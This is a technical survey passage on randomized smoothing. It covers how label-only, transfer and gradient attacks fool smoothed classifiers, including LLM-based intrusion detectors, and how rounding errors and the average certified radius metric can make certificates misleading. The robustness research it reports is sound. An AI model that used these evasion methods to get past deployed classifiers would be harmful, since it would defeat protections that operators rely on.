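A classifier that takes a majority of 10 votes can give different answers to the same image, so an altered image may fool it on one query and not on the next. Maho and colleagues therefore attach a probability to the definition. An image x′ is an adversarial example of level Pa for the original x if

P(gₙ(x′) ≠ g(x)) ≥ Pa,

where gₙ is the classifier that uses n votes and g is the ideal smoothed classifier. With two classes and an odd number of votes, level 0.5 is reached exactly at the boundary of g. A higher level requires a point further beyond it.

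The extra distance can be small. For the majority to be wrong 80% of the time, the correct class's vote share has to fall to about 38% with 11 votes, or 46% with 101. If the base classifier's boundary is flat, an input reaches those shares 0.31σ and 0.10σ past it. Both distances are less than 0.1 at σ = 0.25. Maho and colleagues found that requiring an 80% error rate instead of 50% made little difference to the distortions.

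Testing this probability directly would take many repeated queries, so they instead accepted an image if at least a fraction Pa of its n votes were wrong. At the 80% level, this test is stricter than the definition, since 100 votes must include 80 wrong ones. At the 50% level with 10 votes, it is too lenient. If the correct class has a true vote share of 60%, so that g is still right, a batch of 10 contains at least five wrong votes 37% of the time. Some of the reported successes at that level may therefore lie slightly inside the boundary of g.

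### Why fewer votes hindered the attacks

All three attacks needed larger perturbations when the classifier used fewer votes. Maho and colleagues attribute this to the binary search, the only component the attacks share. Each step of the search tests whether the midpoint of an interval is on the correct side of the boundary, then discards half of the interval based on the result. At a point where the correct class has 60% of the votes, the result is wrong about 27% of the time with 10 votes but only 2% of the time with 100 (breaking ties at random). One wrong result can discard the half that contains the boundary, and an ordinary binary search never returns to a discarded half.

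An error in HopSkipJump's binary search also affects its next step, which estimates the boundary's direction from the point the search returns. If that point is too far from the boundary, all the altered copies get the same label, and the attack can't estimate a direction from them. Maho and colleagues saw the attack crash for this reason. RayS uses binary search only to refine its result, and the number of votes affected it less.

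They conclude that a few votes are enough for a practical defence. *Closing the Gap* (2023) likewise describes label-only attacks as especially vulnerable to randomised inputs, because they assume a deterministic classifier. But an attacker can drop that assumption.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) had already done so in *PopSkipJump*. They replaced a small share of a handwritten-digit classifier's answers with random wrong labels, which leaves the majority answer at every point unchanged. The table gives the median distance of the adversarial examples from the original images, as an L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of dimensions.

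| Random wrong answers | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, each query asked three times | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

When 10% of the answers are wrong, HopSkipJump makes the classifier look six times as robust, although its decision boundary has not moved. PopSkipJump estimates how unreliable the answers are near the boundary and uses more queries where they are noisier. It also remained effective against classifiers that add Gaussian noise to the input, though in that test each answer was a single vote.

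The adapted attack can need a million queries per image at high noise levels, so randomness protects a service that limits queries, but an attacker with enough queries can overcome it. Cutting the number of votes to ten also leaves almost no certificate, because at α = 0.001 even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.003σ.

### Why more noise helped little

A larger σ raises the maximum certified radius, but Maho and colleagues found that it gave little extra protection against the three attacks. The retrained network at σ = 0.25 was about as accurate and robust as the ordinary one at σ = 0.15. Against RayS, it was less robust than the ordinary network without smoothing. The σ = 0.25 test also used a different network, so only the comparison between σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.15 isolates the effect of σ.

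One reason is that the vote is evenly split at the smoothed classifier's boundary for any σ. The number of votes determines how erratic the answers are there, while σ affects only how far the erratic zone extends. Maho and colleagues also found that smoothing changed the estimated direction of the boundary little, as long as the attacker's test perturbations were larger than the smoothing noise.

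More noise doesn't reliably move the boundary away from the image either. For an image at a distance βσ from the base classifier's boundary, Maho and colleagues approximate the share of noisy copies that land on the other side as

Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2),

where the κᵢ are the boundary's curvatures in each direction, in units where σ = 1. For a flat boundary, every κᵢ is zero and smoothing leaves the boundary where it was. Where the wrong class bulges into the correct region, smoothing pushes the boundary away from the image. Where the wrong class wraps around the image, as in the slab, smoothing pulls the boundary closer. Raising σ strengthens both effects, and it costs accuracy in any case.

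### Thirty times the radius and twice the radius

Cohen and colleagues' gradient attack changed the prediction for 53% of certified images within 2R. This is consistent with query attacks finding distortions of 30R, because an error at one distance doesn't rule out errors closer in. For example, if an image has a certified radius of 0.4, a query attack might fool the classifier at a distance of 12 and a gradient attack at 0.7. Both errors are real, and the true radius is between 0.4 and 0.7.

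The two studies are most comparable at σ = 0.25, where both smoothed a network trained on noisy images. The certified radii in the 2019 attack could not exceed about 0.98, so its successful perturbations within 2R all had norms below 2. The query attacks on the retrained network produced perturbations with average norms of at least about 12. If the two networks are similar, the query attacks missed much smaller successful perturbations for many images.

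That is unsurprising, because outputs alone give a poor estimate of direction in so many dimensions. Even if the answers were noiseless, the boundary were flat and all 2,000 queries went to one estimate, that estimate would be about 85 degrees away from the true direction, according to a formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. HopSkipJump has fewer queries for each estimate because it has to divide them among many estimates and the binary searches between them.

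The two experiments also differ in ways that rule out a direct comparison of their ratios:

| | Cohen and colleagues | Maho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Gradients | Labels only |
| Base classifier | Trained on noisy images | Ordinary ResNet-50, or one retrained on noisy images |
| σ | 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.15; 0.25 for the retrained network |
| Images | Correctly classified and certified | 200 random validation images |
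| Goal | Any error within 1.5R or 2R | The smallest perturbation found in 2,000 queries |
| Computation per image | 20,000 gradients | Up to 200,000 votes |
| Test of success | The smoothed prediction changes | Enough of 10 to 100 votes are wrong |
| Reported result | Share of images, each measured against its own R | Average distortion, compared with the general level of certified radii |

The last row matters because an average can be large even if the attack comes close to the certified radius on many images, so the factor of 30 is not a typical ratio for a single image. The sampling ceiling inflates this factor further at low noise, since at σ = 0.05 even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.19.

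Maho and colleagues write that none of the earlier smoothing papers they cite considered attacking the method, although they cite the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues.

### Transfer attacks on an intrusion detector

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* tests smoothing outside image recognition. Its base classifiers are language models with 8 billion parameters that read a text description of a network connection and name the type of traffic. An attacker can choose some features of the connection, such as the size of outgoing packets, but not others, such as the server's response. The method adds noise only to the features the attacker controls (14 of 25 in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset and 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021), and the certificate covers only changes to those features.

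The attack comes from a companion paper, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026). Without querying the language model, the attacker trains a substitute classifier made of decision trees and perturbs each input with 20 steps of PGD under an L∞ limit. Decision trees have no usable gradient, so the attack shifts each feature by 0.001 and measures how the loss changes.

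In the smoothing study, a majority of 20 votes decided each prediction under attack, with σ = 0.25. At L∞ budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, smoothing lowered the attack success rate by 7.4 and 10.5 percentage points on CIC-IDS-2018 and by 2.4 and 4.7 points on HIKARI-2021. The paper reports average reductions of 7.5 and 3.6 points, but its two figures for CIC-IDS-2018 average 9.0.

The attack had little success even against language models that were fine-tuned on noisy data but not smoothed. The reductions imply success rates of 16% and 19% on CIC-IDS-2018, and 4% and 5% on HIKARI-2021. In the companion paper, the same kind of attack succeeded on average 69% of the time on CIC-IDS-2018 and 31% on HIKARI-2021 against models without that noise training. Training on noise may therefore have contributed more to robustness than voting, but the models and data scaling also differed between the two papers.

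### Do 200 votes explain the margin?

The paper attributes a margin of up to 30 points to certifying with 200 votes. That figure comes from HIKARI-2021, and on CIC-IDS-2018 the margin reaches 32 points. The paper's results allow a test of that explanation.

Of the two measures, only certified accuracy covers all inputs. Judging by their certified accuracies, the attacked models were Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 and LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021. Their smoothed versions classified 79% and 88% of all inputs correctly, respectively. Multiplying the other measure by these shares gives approximate figures for all inputs, which can be compared with certified accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages.

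| Dataset and L∞ budget | Reported accuracy under attack | Converted to all inputs | Certified at the same number in L2 | Certified at an L2 radius that covers the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.05 | 91.4 | 72 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.15 | 91.4 | 72 | 59.4 | 0 |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.05 | 98.4 | 87 | 81.7 | 65.0 |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.15 | 100.0 | 88 | 70.0 | 0 |

Using a common denominator alone reduces the margin at 0.05 from 24 points to about 5 on CIC-IDS-2018, and from 17 to about 5 on HIKARI-2021. At 0.15, the margin falls from 32 points to 13 on CIC-IDS-2018, and from 30 to 18 on HIKARI-2021.

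The number of votes has a smaller effect. Certifying the same models with 1,000 votes instead of 200 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 by 0.6 points on CIC-IDS-2018 and 4.1 on HIKARI-2021. An input needs about 69% of 200 votes or 63% of 1,000 to be certified at that radius, so the extra votes help only the few inputs whose share lies between those values. Sampling therefore explains little of the original margin at 0.05, though it could account for most of the 5 points that remain on HIKARI-2021. The paper doesn't report the same comparison at 0.15.

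The mismatched norms favor the attacker, so they can't explain why accuracy under attack was so high. An L∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change every controllable feature by 0.05. The L2 norm of such a change is 0.05 × √14, or 0.19, with 14 features, and 0.25 with 25 features. The attacker could therefore go 3.7 or 5 times as far as the certified radius of 0.05.

The last column corrects for this by using an L2 radius large enough to contain every change the attacker can make. At the 0.05 budget, the margins are then about 17 points on CIC-IDS-2018 and 22 on HIKARI-2021. At 0.15, the required radii are 0.56 and 0.75, but 200 votes can certify at most 0.46, so certified accuracy is zero. The number of votes does limit certified accuracy in this comparison, but the paper draws its conclusion from a different one.

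The mismatch also means the test can't check the certificates. A perturbation within the L∞ budget could change a certified prediction without violating the L2 guarantee, so even many successful attacks would not have shown that a certificate was wrong.

### How little a failed transfer attack shows

After these corrections, the remaining margin could come from loose certificates or from a weak attack. Transfer success depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, Li used the same substitute to test two attacks on the same unsmoothed language models. PGD perturbations succeeded 54% of the time, while a greedy method that changes one feature at a time succeeded 0.5% of the time. An evaluator who had tried only the greedy attack would have judged the models almost perfectly robust.

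The success of a transfer attack also depends on how well the substitute model matches the target. On four of the five datasets, PGD perturbations built on decision trees fooled a small neural network at most 6.4% of the time. Li attributes this to poor transfer between the two kinds of model and doesn't treat it as evidence that the neural network is robust. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) also finds that success varies with both attack and target, and recommends testing several families of attack.

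Transfer attacks on smoothed image classifiers show a similar spread. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on a smoothed classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 brightness levels, which allows an L2 norm of up to about 24. A basic iterative attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but the smoothed classifier got only 26.2% wrong, rising to 43.1% with a stronger transfer method, GRA. Both figures for the smoothed classifier include images it would have misclassified without any attack, so the attacks caused fewer errors than these figures suggest. Gradient attacks have succeeded at norms below 2 on a smoothed ImageNet classifier, so the smoothed classifier's correct answers here reflect the weakness of the transfer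 attacks more than the distance to the nearest error.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares a transferred attack with one adapted to smoothing, both aimed at a score that estimates how likely a model's answer about an image is to be correct. Smoothing seemed to protect the score from transferred perturbations, but an attack that averaged over the smoothing noise shifted it up to 19 times as far. Under that attack, the chance that a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one fell to between 10% and 20%, compared with 50% for random scores. The intrusion-detection study includes no such adapted attack, so its low attack success rates don't show how the smoothed detector would perform against one.

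## Smoothed models compared with undefended and adversarially trained ones

Comparing a smoothed model with an undefended baseline shows how much smoothing adds to ordinary training, and comparing it with an adversarially trained model shows whether a defence without a certificate would have done better.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Evaluators should test all the models on the same images, with the same norm and perturbation budget, but use an attack suited to each model. Plain PGD or a suite such as AutoAttack works for an undefended or adversarially trained network, while an attack on a smoothed classifier should use gradients averaged over the noise. If evaluators build perturbations on the undefended network and reuse them on the smoothed one, they are comparing a white-box attack with a transfer attack, which makes the smoothed model look more robust than it is.

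Equal attack effort is harder to define. A 20-step attack with 128 noise samples per step computes 2,560 gradients, enough for 128 runs of 20 steps against a plain network. Matching the number of steps therefore means attacking the plain network with much less computation, while matching the computation may leave too few noise samples to attack the smoothed classifier well. Strengthening each attack until its success rate stops rising is better than matching either one.

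A difference between models can be credited to the defence only if they also share the same architecture and training data. Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.25 from 73% to 81% just by adding data. They first trained the network on shrunken ImageNet images, then used 500,000 images labelled by another network.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose an evaluator attacks three models on the same 1,000 images with the same L2 budget. The counts are invented.

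| | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 950 | 900 | 770 |
| Lost to the attack | 900 | 200 | 170 |
| Attack success rate | 94.7% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Empirical robust accuracy | 5% | 70% | 60% |
| Certified at this budget | none | none | 500 |
| True robust accuracy | 0 to 5% | 0 to 70% | 50 to 60% |

The adversarially trained and smoothed models have similar attack success rates, but the adversarially trained model gets 100 more images right under attack because it got 130 more right beforehand. Percentages with different denominators are even more confusing to compare. The 500 certified images are 65% of the 770 that the smoothed model gets right without an attack, while its 60% accuracy under attack is a share of all the test images. Certified accuracy therefore seems higher than accuracy under attack, which is impossible when both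 are shares of the same images.

The last row shows which rankings the evaluator can prove. At this budget, the smoothed model is more robust than the undefended one, because its robust accuracy is at least 50% and the undefended model's is at most 5% (leaving aside the small chance of wrong certificates). The smoothed and adversarially trained models can't be ranked, because their ranges overlap. A stronger attack might lower the adversarially trained model's upper bound from 70% to below 50%, which would prove that the smoothed model is more robust. No attack could prove the reverse, because attacks only lower the upper bounds and the adversarially trained model has no lower bound above zero.

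### Undefended networks and other certified defences

Cohen and colleagues compared smoothed and undefended models in a way that can prove the smoothed ones are more robust. They trained a network with the same architecture as their base classifier on clean images, attacked it with DeepFool in the L2 norm, and plotted its accuracy under attack alongside the certified accuracy of their smoothed models. The smoothed models' certified accuracy was substantially higher on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

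A stronger attack than DeepFool would probably have found smaller perturbations and so lowered the undefended network's curve. Since no attack can lower a valid certificate, the result is conservative. The comparison would have been much weaker if Cohen and colleagues had used the smoothed models' accuracy under attack instead of their certified accuracy, because high accuracy could then have resulted from a poor attack.

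Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with certified defences that analyse the network itself. The strongest was a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues, whose largest public model was a small residual network. A smoothed 110-layer network certified more images than that model at every radius. To control for network size, Cohen and colleagues then smoothed a network with the same small architecture, and it still did better at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the older training method, which restricts a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero.

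Both certified accuracies in that comparison are lower bounds on true robust accuracy. The comparison therefore shows which method can certify more robustness, but the network with the lower certified accuracy might still have the higher true robust accuracy. The guarantees also differ slightly, since the older certificates, unlike those from smoothing, have no failure probability.

Salman and colleagues also compared smoothed models with L∞ defences. A change of at most 2/255 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of at most 0.435, so an L2 certificate of that size covers every such change. Their best smoothed model certified 68.2% of images this way, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. A single network trained with an earlier L∞ method by Wong and Kolter certified 53.9%, with a clean accuracy of 68.3%.

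The conversion puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because the L2 ball also contains many perturbations that exceed the L∞ limit. But Salman and colleagues chose the best model from all those in their paper, including those trained with extra data, so some of the lead may come from the data.

### Training against attacks on the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues combine adversarial training with smoothing. For each training image, they draw between one and eight noise vectors and use their SmoothAdv attack to find a perturbation that makes the averaged prediction wrong. They then train the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image, reusing the same noise vectors. The certificate still comes from running CERTIFY on the finished model, because the training itself provides no guarantee.

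The size of the perturbations used in training determines which radii benefit. In one set of CIFAR-10 models with σ = 0.5, training with perturbations of up to 0.25 gave a clean accuracy of 64% and a certified accuracy of 15% at r = 1.5. With perturbations of up to 2.0, clean accuracy was 47% and certified accuracy at the same radius was 26%.

Salman and colleagues found that SmoothAdv training gave noticeably better certified accuracy than ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier. They tested two versions of ordinary adversarial training, one that trains on PGD examples of the base classifier and another that adds Gaussian noise to those examples first. They then smoothed all the resulting networks and compared the best certified accuracy at each radius.

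All the methods in this test used two attack steps, and SmoothAdv used a single noise vector. With one vector, SmoothAdv is PGD on a noisy image, so it differs from the second version only in adding the training noise before the attack rather than after it. Its advantage in this test therefore came from attacking the network at noisy inputs, where the smoothed classifier evaluates it, and not from averaging over noise vectors. Models trained with more noise vectors tended to have even higher certified accuracy.

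On CIFAR-10, the SmoothAdv models' certified accuracy exceeds the earlier noise-trained models' accuracy under attack. The SmoothAdv models are therefore more robust, and tighter certificates alone can't explain the improvement.

No result of this kind compares smoothed models with adversarially trained networks used without smoothing. Salman and colleagues write that ordinary adversarial training gives good empirical robust accuracy, but they smoothed those networks before testing them. Their experiment therefore measures how well each kind of training prepares a network for smoothing.

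### Reading an attack score against a certificate

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially trained models by their accuracy under a standard suite of attacks. People often compare such scores with the certified accuracy of smoothed models and call the difference the price of a proof. But the difference has two parts. If E is empirical robust accuracy and C is certified accuracy, then

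E(adversarially trained) − C(smoothed) = [E(adversarially trained) − E(smoothed)] + [E(smoothed) − C(smoothed)].

The first bracket compares two models under attack. The second is the smoothed model's certified-empirical gap, and only the second can include looseness in the certificate. In the 1,000-image example, each bracket accounts for 10 points of the 20-point difference.

At r = 0.5, the best certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models was 43%, and accuracy under attack was less than 15 points higher. If an adversarially trained network kept 80% accuracy under attack at the same radius, it would be 37 points above the certified accuracy. More than 22 of those points would be the difference between the two models' accuracies under attack. The rest, fewer than 15, could come from a loose certificate, though some might instead come from a weak attack on the smoothed model.

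Even the 22-point lead wouldn't prove that the adversarially trained network was more robust, since a better attack might eliminate it. The split is unknown for newer smoothed models because they lack comparable attack results.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of training the base classifier, including one of their own. They used the same 110-layer architecture and certification procedure on CIFAR-10 as the 2019 papers. The table compares the best result at each radius with the best SmoothAdv results from 2019, all given as certified accuracy in percent.

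| Radius r | SmoothAdv, 2019 | SmoothAdv with extra data, 2019 | Best of seven methods, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73 | 81 | 69.1 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 63 | 59.3 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 52 | 48.3 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 40 | 38.9 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 30 | 29.0 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 19 | 20.6 |
| 2.25 | 16 | 17 | 18.3 |

The newer methods are at most about one point better than SmoothAdv without extra data between r = 0.5 and r = 1.5, and two or three points better at r = 2.0 and above. The lower figure at r = 0.25 is probably due to the choice of noise, since the 2025 comparison has no model with σ below 0.25. ImageNet results are similar. Certified accuracy at r = 0.5 was 56% in 2019 and 55.8% in 2025, and at r = 2.0 it was 28% in 2019 and 27.0% in 2025.

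The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer methods because Salman and colleagues picked the best model at each radius from a large grid of settings, whereas Sun and colleagues tested one model per method and noise level. But the table suggests that new training methods for this kind of network have added little in the six years since 2019, and that extra data helped more than these methods at small radii.

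The baseline has also improved. Training with noise alone gave 43% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 in 2019 and 50.0% in Sun and colleagues' version, which trains on four noisy copies of each image at a time. Against this better-trained baseline, SmoothAdv's original 15-point lead at that radius shrinks by about half.

Neither study includes classifiers that put a diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary network, so the table does not show the highest certified accuracy a smoothed classifier can reach. The denoiser is a second network with its own training data. These classifiers use the same certificate formula as the models in the table, so any lead they have would come from differences between the models.

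Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that takes a vote over random changes to the network's weights and its input. They prove a limit on its error rate across the whole data distribution that holds for all perturbations within a certain radius. Both the limit and the radius depend partly on how far each layer can stretch a vector, so Jin and colleagues add a training penalty that discourages a layer's weight vectors from pointing in similar directions. They report higher certified robustness for little extra training time.

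### The average certified radius

Papers published between 2020 and 2024 reported steady progress, and many measured it by the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius r.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten customised the base classifier and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius (ACR) and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

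They argue that the measure is misleading, starting with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class. Noise never changes its answer, so every vote is unanimous. With K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the images if it always returns the most common class. Its ACR is therefore at least (σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), where N is the number of votes. This grows without limit as N increases, and exceeds any chosen value M once

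N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

(The proof in the paper prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.)

The number of votes required soon becomes impractical. With ten classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, an ACR of 0.5 takes about 24 million votes. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase ACR. With the usual 100,000 votes and σ = 2.25, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat has a clean accuracy of 10% but an ACR of 0.86, which is higher than the best trained model's 0.844 in Sun and colleagues' comparison.

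The number of votes can also change which of two models has the higher ACR. One example is a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1, where one model is a constant classifier and the other gives the correct class a vote share of 0.9 on every image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 votes (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). With 100,000 votes its ACR is much higher, at 1.91 against 1.26, because it certifies half of the images out to a radius of 3.81, while the other model certifies all of them out to 1.26.

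More generally, ACR gives more weight to improvements on images that are already easy to classify. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Near the sampling ceiling, a small increase in pA adds over 1,000 times as much to the radius as the same increase just above one half, while increases below one half add nothing.

### Do the gains come from easy images?

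Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. The specialised methods left more images with pA near 1 than training on noise alone did, but also more with pA near 0. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, in percent. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard images.

| Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
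| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

ACR rises from each row to the next, while accuracy on unperturbed images (r = 0) falls.

Sun and colleagues designed their training method to exploit the average certified radius (ACR). Partway through training, they discard images with a low pA, then show the network easy images more often, based on an estimate of each image's certified radius. At σ = 1.0, they discarded 42% of the training images and still reached an ACR of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier method. At σ = 0.25, it is doubtful that they improved on the previous best of 0.562, because their main result was 0.564 but three repeated runs averaged 0.561.

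The third component of the method is a PGD-L2 procedure that finds harder training noise. It starts from a random noise vector. If the network classifies the noisy image correctly, the procedure takes a gradient step that raises the loss, rescales the noise to its original length, and repeats until the network misclassifies the image or the steps run out. Rescaling keeps the noise on a sphere around the image, where all vectors are equally likely under the Gaussian distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the sphere has a typical radius of about 28, and six steps of 0.25 move the noise by at most 1.5.

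Using more steps in this training procedure lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. Going from two steps to ten lowered clean accuracy from 66.2% to 54.1% and raised certified accuracy at r = 1.75 from 14.5% to 24.6%. ACR was highest at six steps. Sun and colleagues did not attack the finished smoothed models, so their results give no upper bound on robust accuracy.

Tests of the separate components only partly support the claim that the gains come at the expense of hard images. At σ = 0.25, discarding low-pA images by itself barely changed clean accuracy (81.2% instead of 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. Showing easy images more often had much the same effect. The harder noise, by contrast, reduced clean accuracy to 76.7%. An image with pA below one half cannot be certified anyway, so discarding it may do little harm at low noise. At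 σ = 1.0, however, discarding low-pA images lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

The methods that ACR rewards can also be the better choice. Someone who needs protection out to r = 1.0 should prefer a certified accuracy of 38.9% to one of 23.7%, even if clean accuracy is lower. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, but they object to summarizing the whole curve in one number. They point out that a face-recognition model could have a high ACR without ever learning some of the faces.

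They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels, as in the table of results since 2019. For models with the same σ, they suggest publishing the distribution of pA, estimated with many votes. One model is better than another for any number of votes if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has more images with pA above that threshold. None of the specialised methods beats training on noise alone by this standard, because noise training is best at thresholds between 0.5 and about 0.65.

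Readers can also use the distribution to work out certified accuracy with fewer votes, without running the network again. At σ = 1.0, certifying r = 0.5 with 100 votes and α = 0.01 requires a pA of about 0.81. Sun and colleagues' model reaches that on 31.6% of images, compared with the 36.5% it certifies at this radius with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. But undefended and adversarially trained networks predict without a vote, so comparing smoothed models with them still requires accuracy at a fixed radius.

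### The cost in clean accuracy

Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet models show how much clean accuracy the extra noise for larger radii costs. The best certified accuracy was 49% at r = 0.5, from a model with a clean accuracy of 67%. At r = 1.0 it was 37%, with a clean accuracy of 57%, and at r = 2.0 it was 19%, with 44%. (The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper pairs the 19% with σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57%. That must be a mistake, since 100,000 votes at σ = 0.50 certify at most 1.90. Salman and colleagues list the same result under σ = 1.00.)

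Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too, so SmoothAdv loses some accuracy beyond what the noise takes away. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy compared with noise training and gains 10 points of certified accuracy at r = 1.0. But better training can also reduce the noise needed for a given radius. At r = 0.75, the best noise-trained model of 2019 certified 32% of images with a clean accuracy of 66%, while the best SmoothAdv model certified 48% with a clean accuracy of 75%.

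Whether smoothing is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. In the 1,000-image example, smoothing lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 77%. If attackers perturb a random share q of all inputs, within the budget, the undefended model's overall accuracy is at most 95 − 90q percent. The smoothed model's is at least 77 − 27q percent, counting only certified images as safe. The smoothed model is therefore sure to be more accurate once q exceeds about 29%. Below about 23%, the undefended model is sure to be more accurate, even if every smoothed prediction that survived the attack is truly robust.

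Few systems face attacks on a quarter of their inputs, so smoothing is rarely worthwhile if all errors are equally harmful. It makes more sense when errors on attacked inputs do much more harm than errors on clean ones. If they do ten times as much harm, smoothing leads to less expected harm once attackers perturb about 4% of the inputs.

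## Failures that certified radii do not show

Certificates have a small probability of failure, but rounding errors can also make them false, which the comparisons so far don't account for. Even a true certificate doesn't guarantee that the classifier will answer under attack, or that its answer will be right.

### A certificate broken by rounding

In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a smoothed classifier of single numbers with a certified radius of 1.26, although its prediction changes at a distance of 0.82. The base classifier subtracts a = 210/255 from its input x, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. Exact arithmetic would always give class 1, but a computer rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits, so some inputs fail the test.

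At x = a with σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies pass, which gives the radius of 1.26 under a simple, cautious confidence bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound in CERTIFY gives 1.9. At x = 0, only 46% pass, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0. If the theorem applied, at least 81% would pass there.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding noise of −0.821 to 0.824 gives 0.003, and adding −0.820 gives 0.004, but no three-digit noise value gives anything in between. Noise added to 0 can give 0.00312. When the base classifier subtracts 0.824 from 0.00312, the computer rounds the result to −0.821. Adding 0.824 back then gives 0.003 instead of 0.00312, so the base classifier can tell that the number did not come from adding noise to 0.824.

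The proof of the certified radius assumes that any noisy value that can arise from one input can also arise from the other, with a known ratio of probabilities. Rounding breaks this assumption, and the effect grows with the number of dimensions. For σ = 1 and nearly every brightness level, Voráček and Hein found another level at most 2/255 away such that a noisy value from the first has less than a 99% chance of being one the second could also produce. If half of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is about two in ten million. The votes at one image therefore give almost no information about the votes at the other, even though the two are at most 0.31 apart in L2 norm.

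Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. Their classifier gets a certified radius of 3.81 at each stored CIFAR-10 test image with σ = 1. Raising 512 randomly chosen pixel values in such an image by one brightness level, a change of norm 0.09, cuts the share of votes for the certified class from nearly 100% to at most 20%.

One two-class CIFAR-10 classifier has 100% certified accuracy at r = 3 on 1,000 test images, yet all of these images have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier near images from a leaked test set and an ordinary network everywhere else. Certifying images that the company had never seen would expose this trick.

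### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

The counterexamples use base classifiers designed to detect rounding. Voráček and Hein also tested whether ordinary training causes the same problem. They took networks trained by Salman and colleagues and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with both the standard procedure and a sound one of their own. The two certified accuracies differed by at most one percentage point, or five images, at each of nine radii, across three sets of networks with four noise levels each. The sound procedure sometimes certified more images than the standard one, so the differences could be due to sampling. Results on ImageNet were also nearly identical. Voráček and Hein warn that failing to find a false certificate does not prove that the standard ones are correct.

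Their procedure avoids rounding errors by working in whole brightness levels. Its base classifier rounds each value to the nearest level and then classifies the image, which is valid because the theorem holds for any function. Each noisy value is then an integer, and the procedure draws it directly, using 64 random bits and a table of probabilities calculated to high precision. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that any value differs from an exact draw is less than four in a million. Adding ordinary noise and then rounding the image would not be enough, because the software that generates the noise also makes rounding errors.

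The extra computing time depends on whether the evaluator draws new noise for each image. All times in the table are in seconds per image on one graphics card.

| Dataset and votes | Standard | Sound, noise reused across images | Sound, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 votes | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 votes | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

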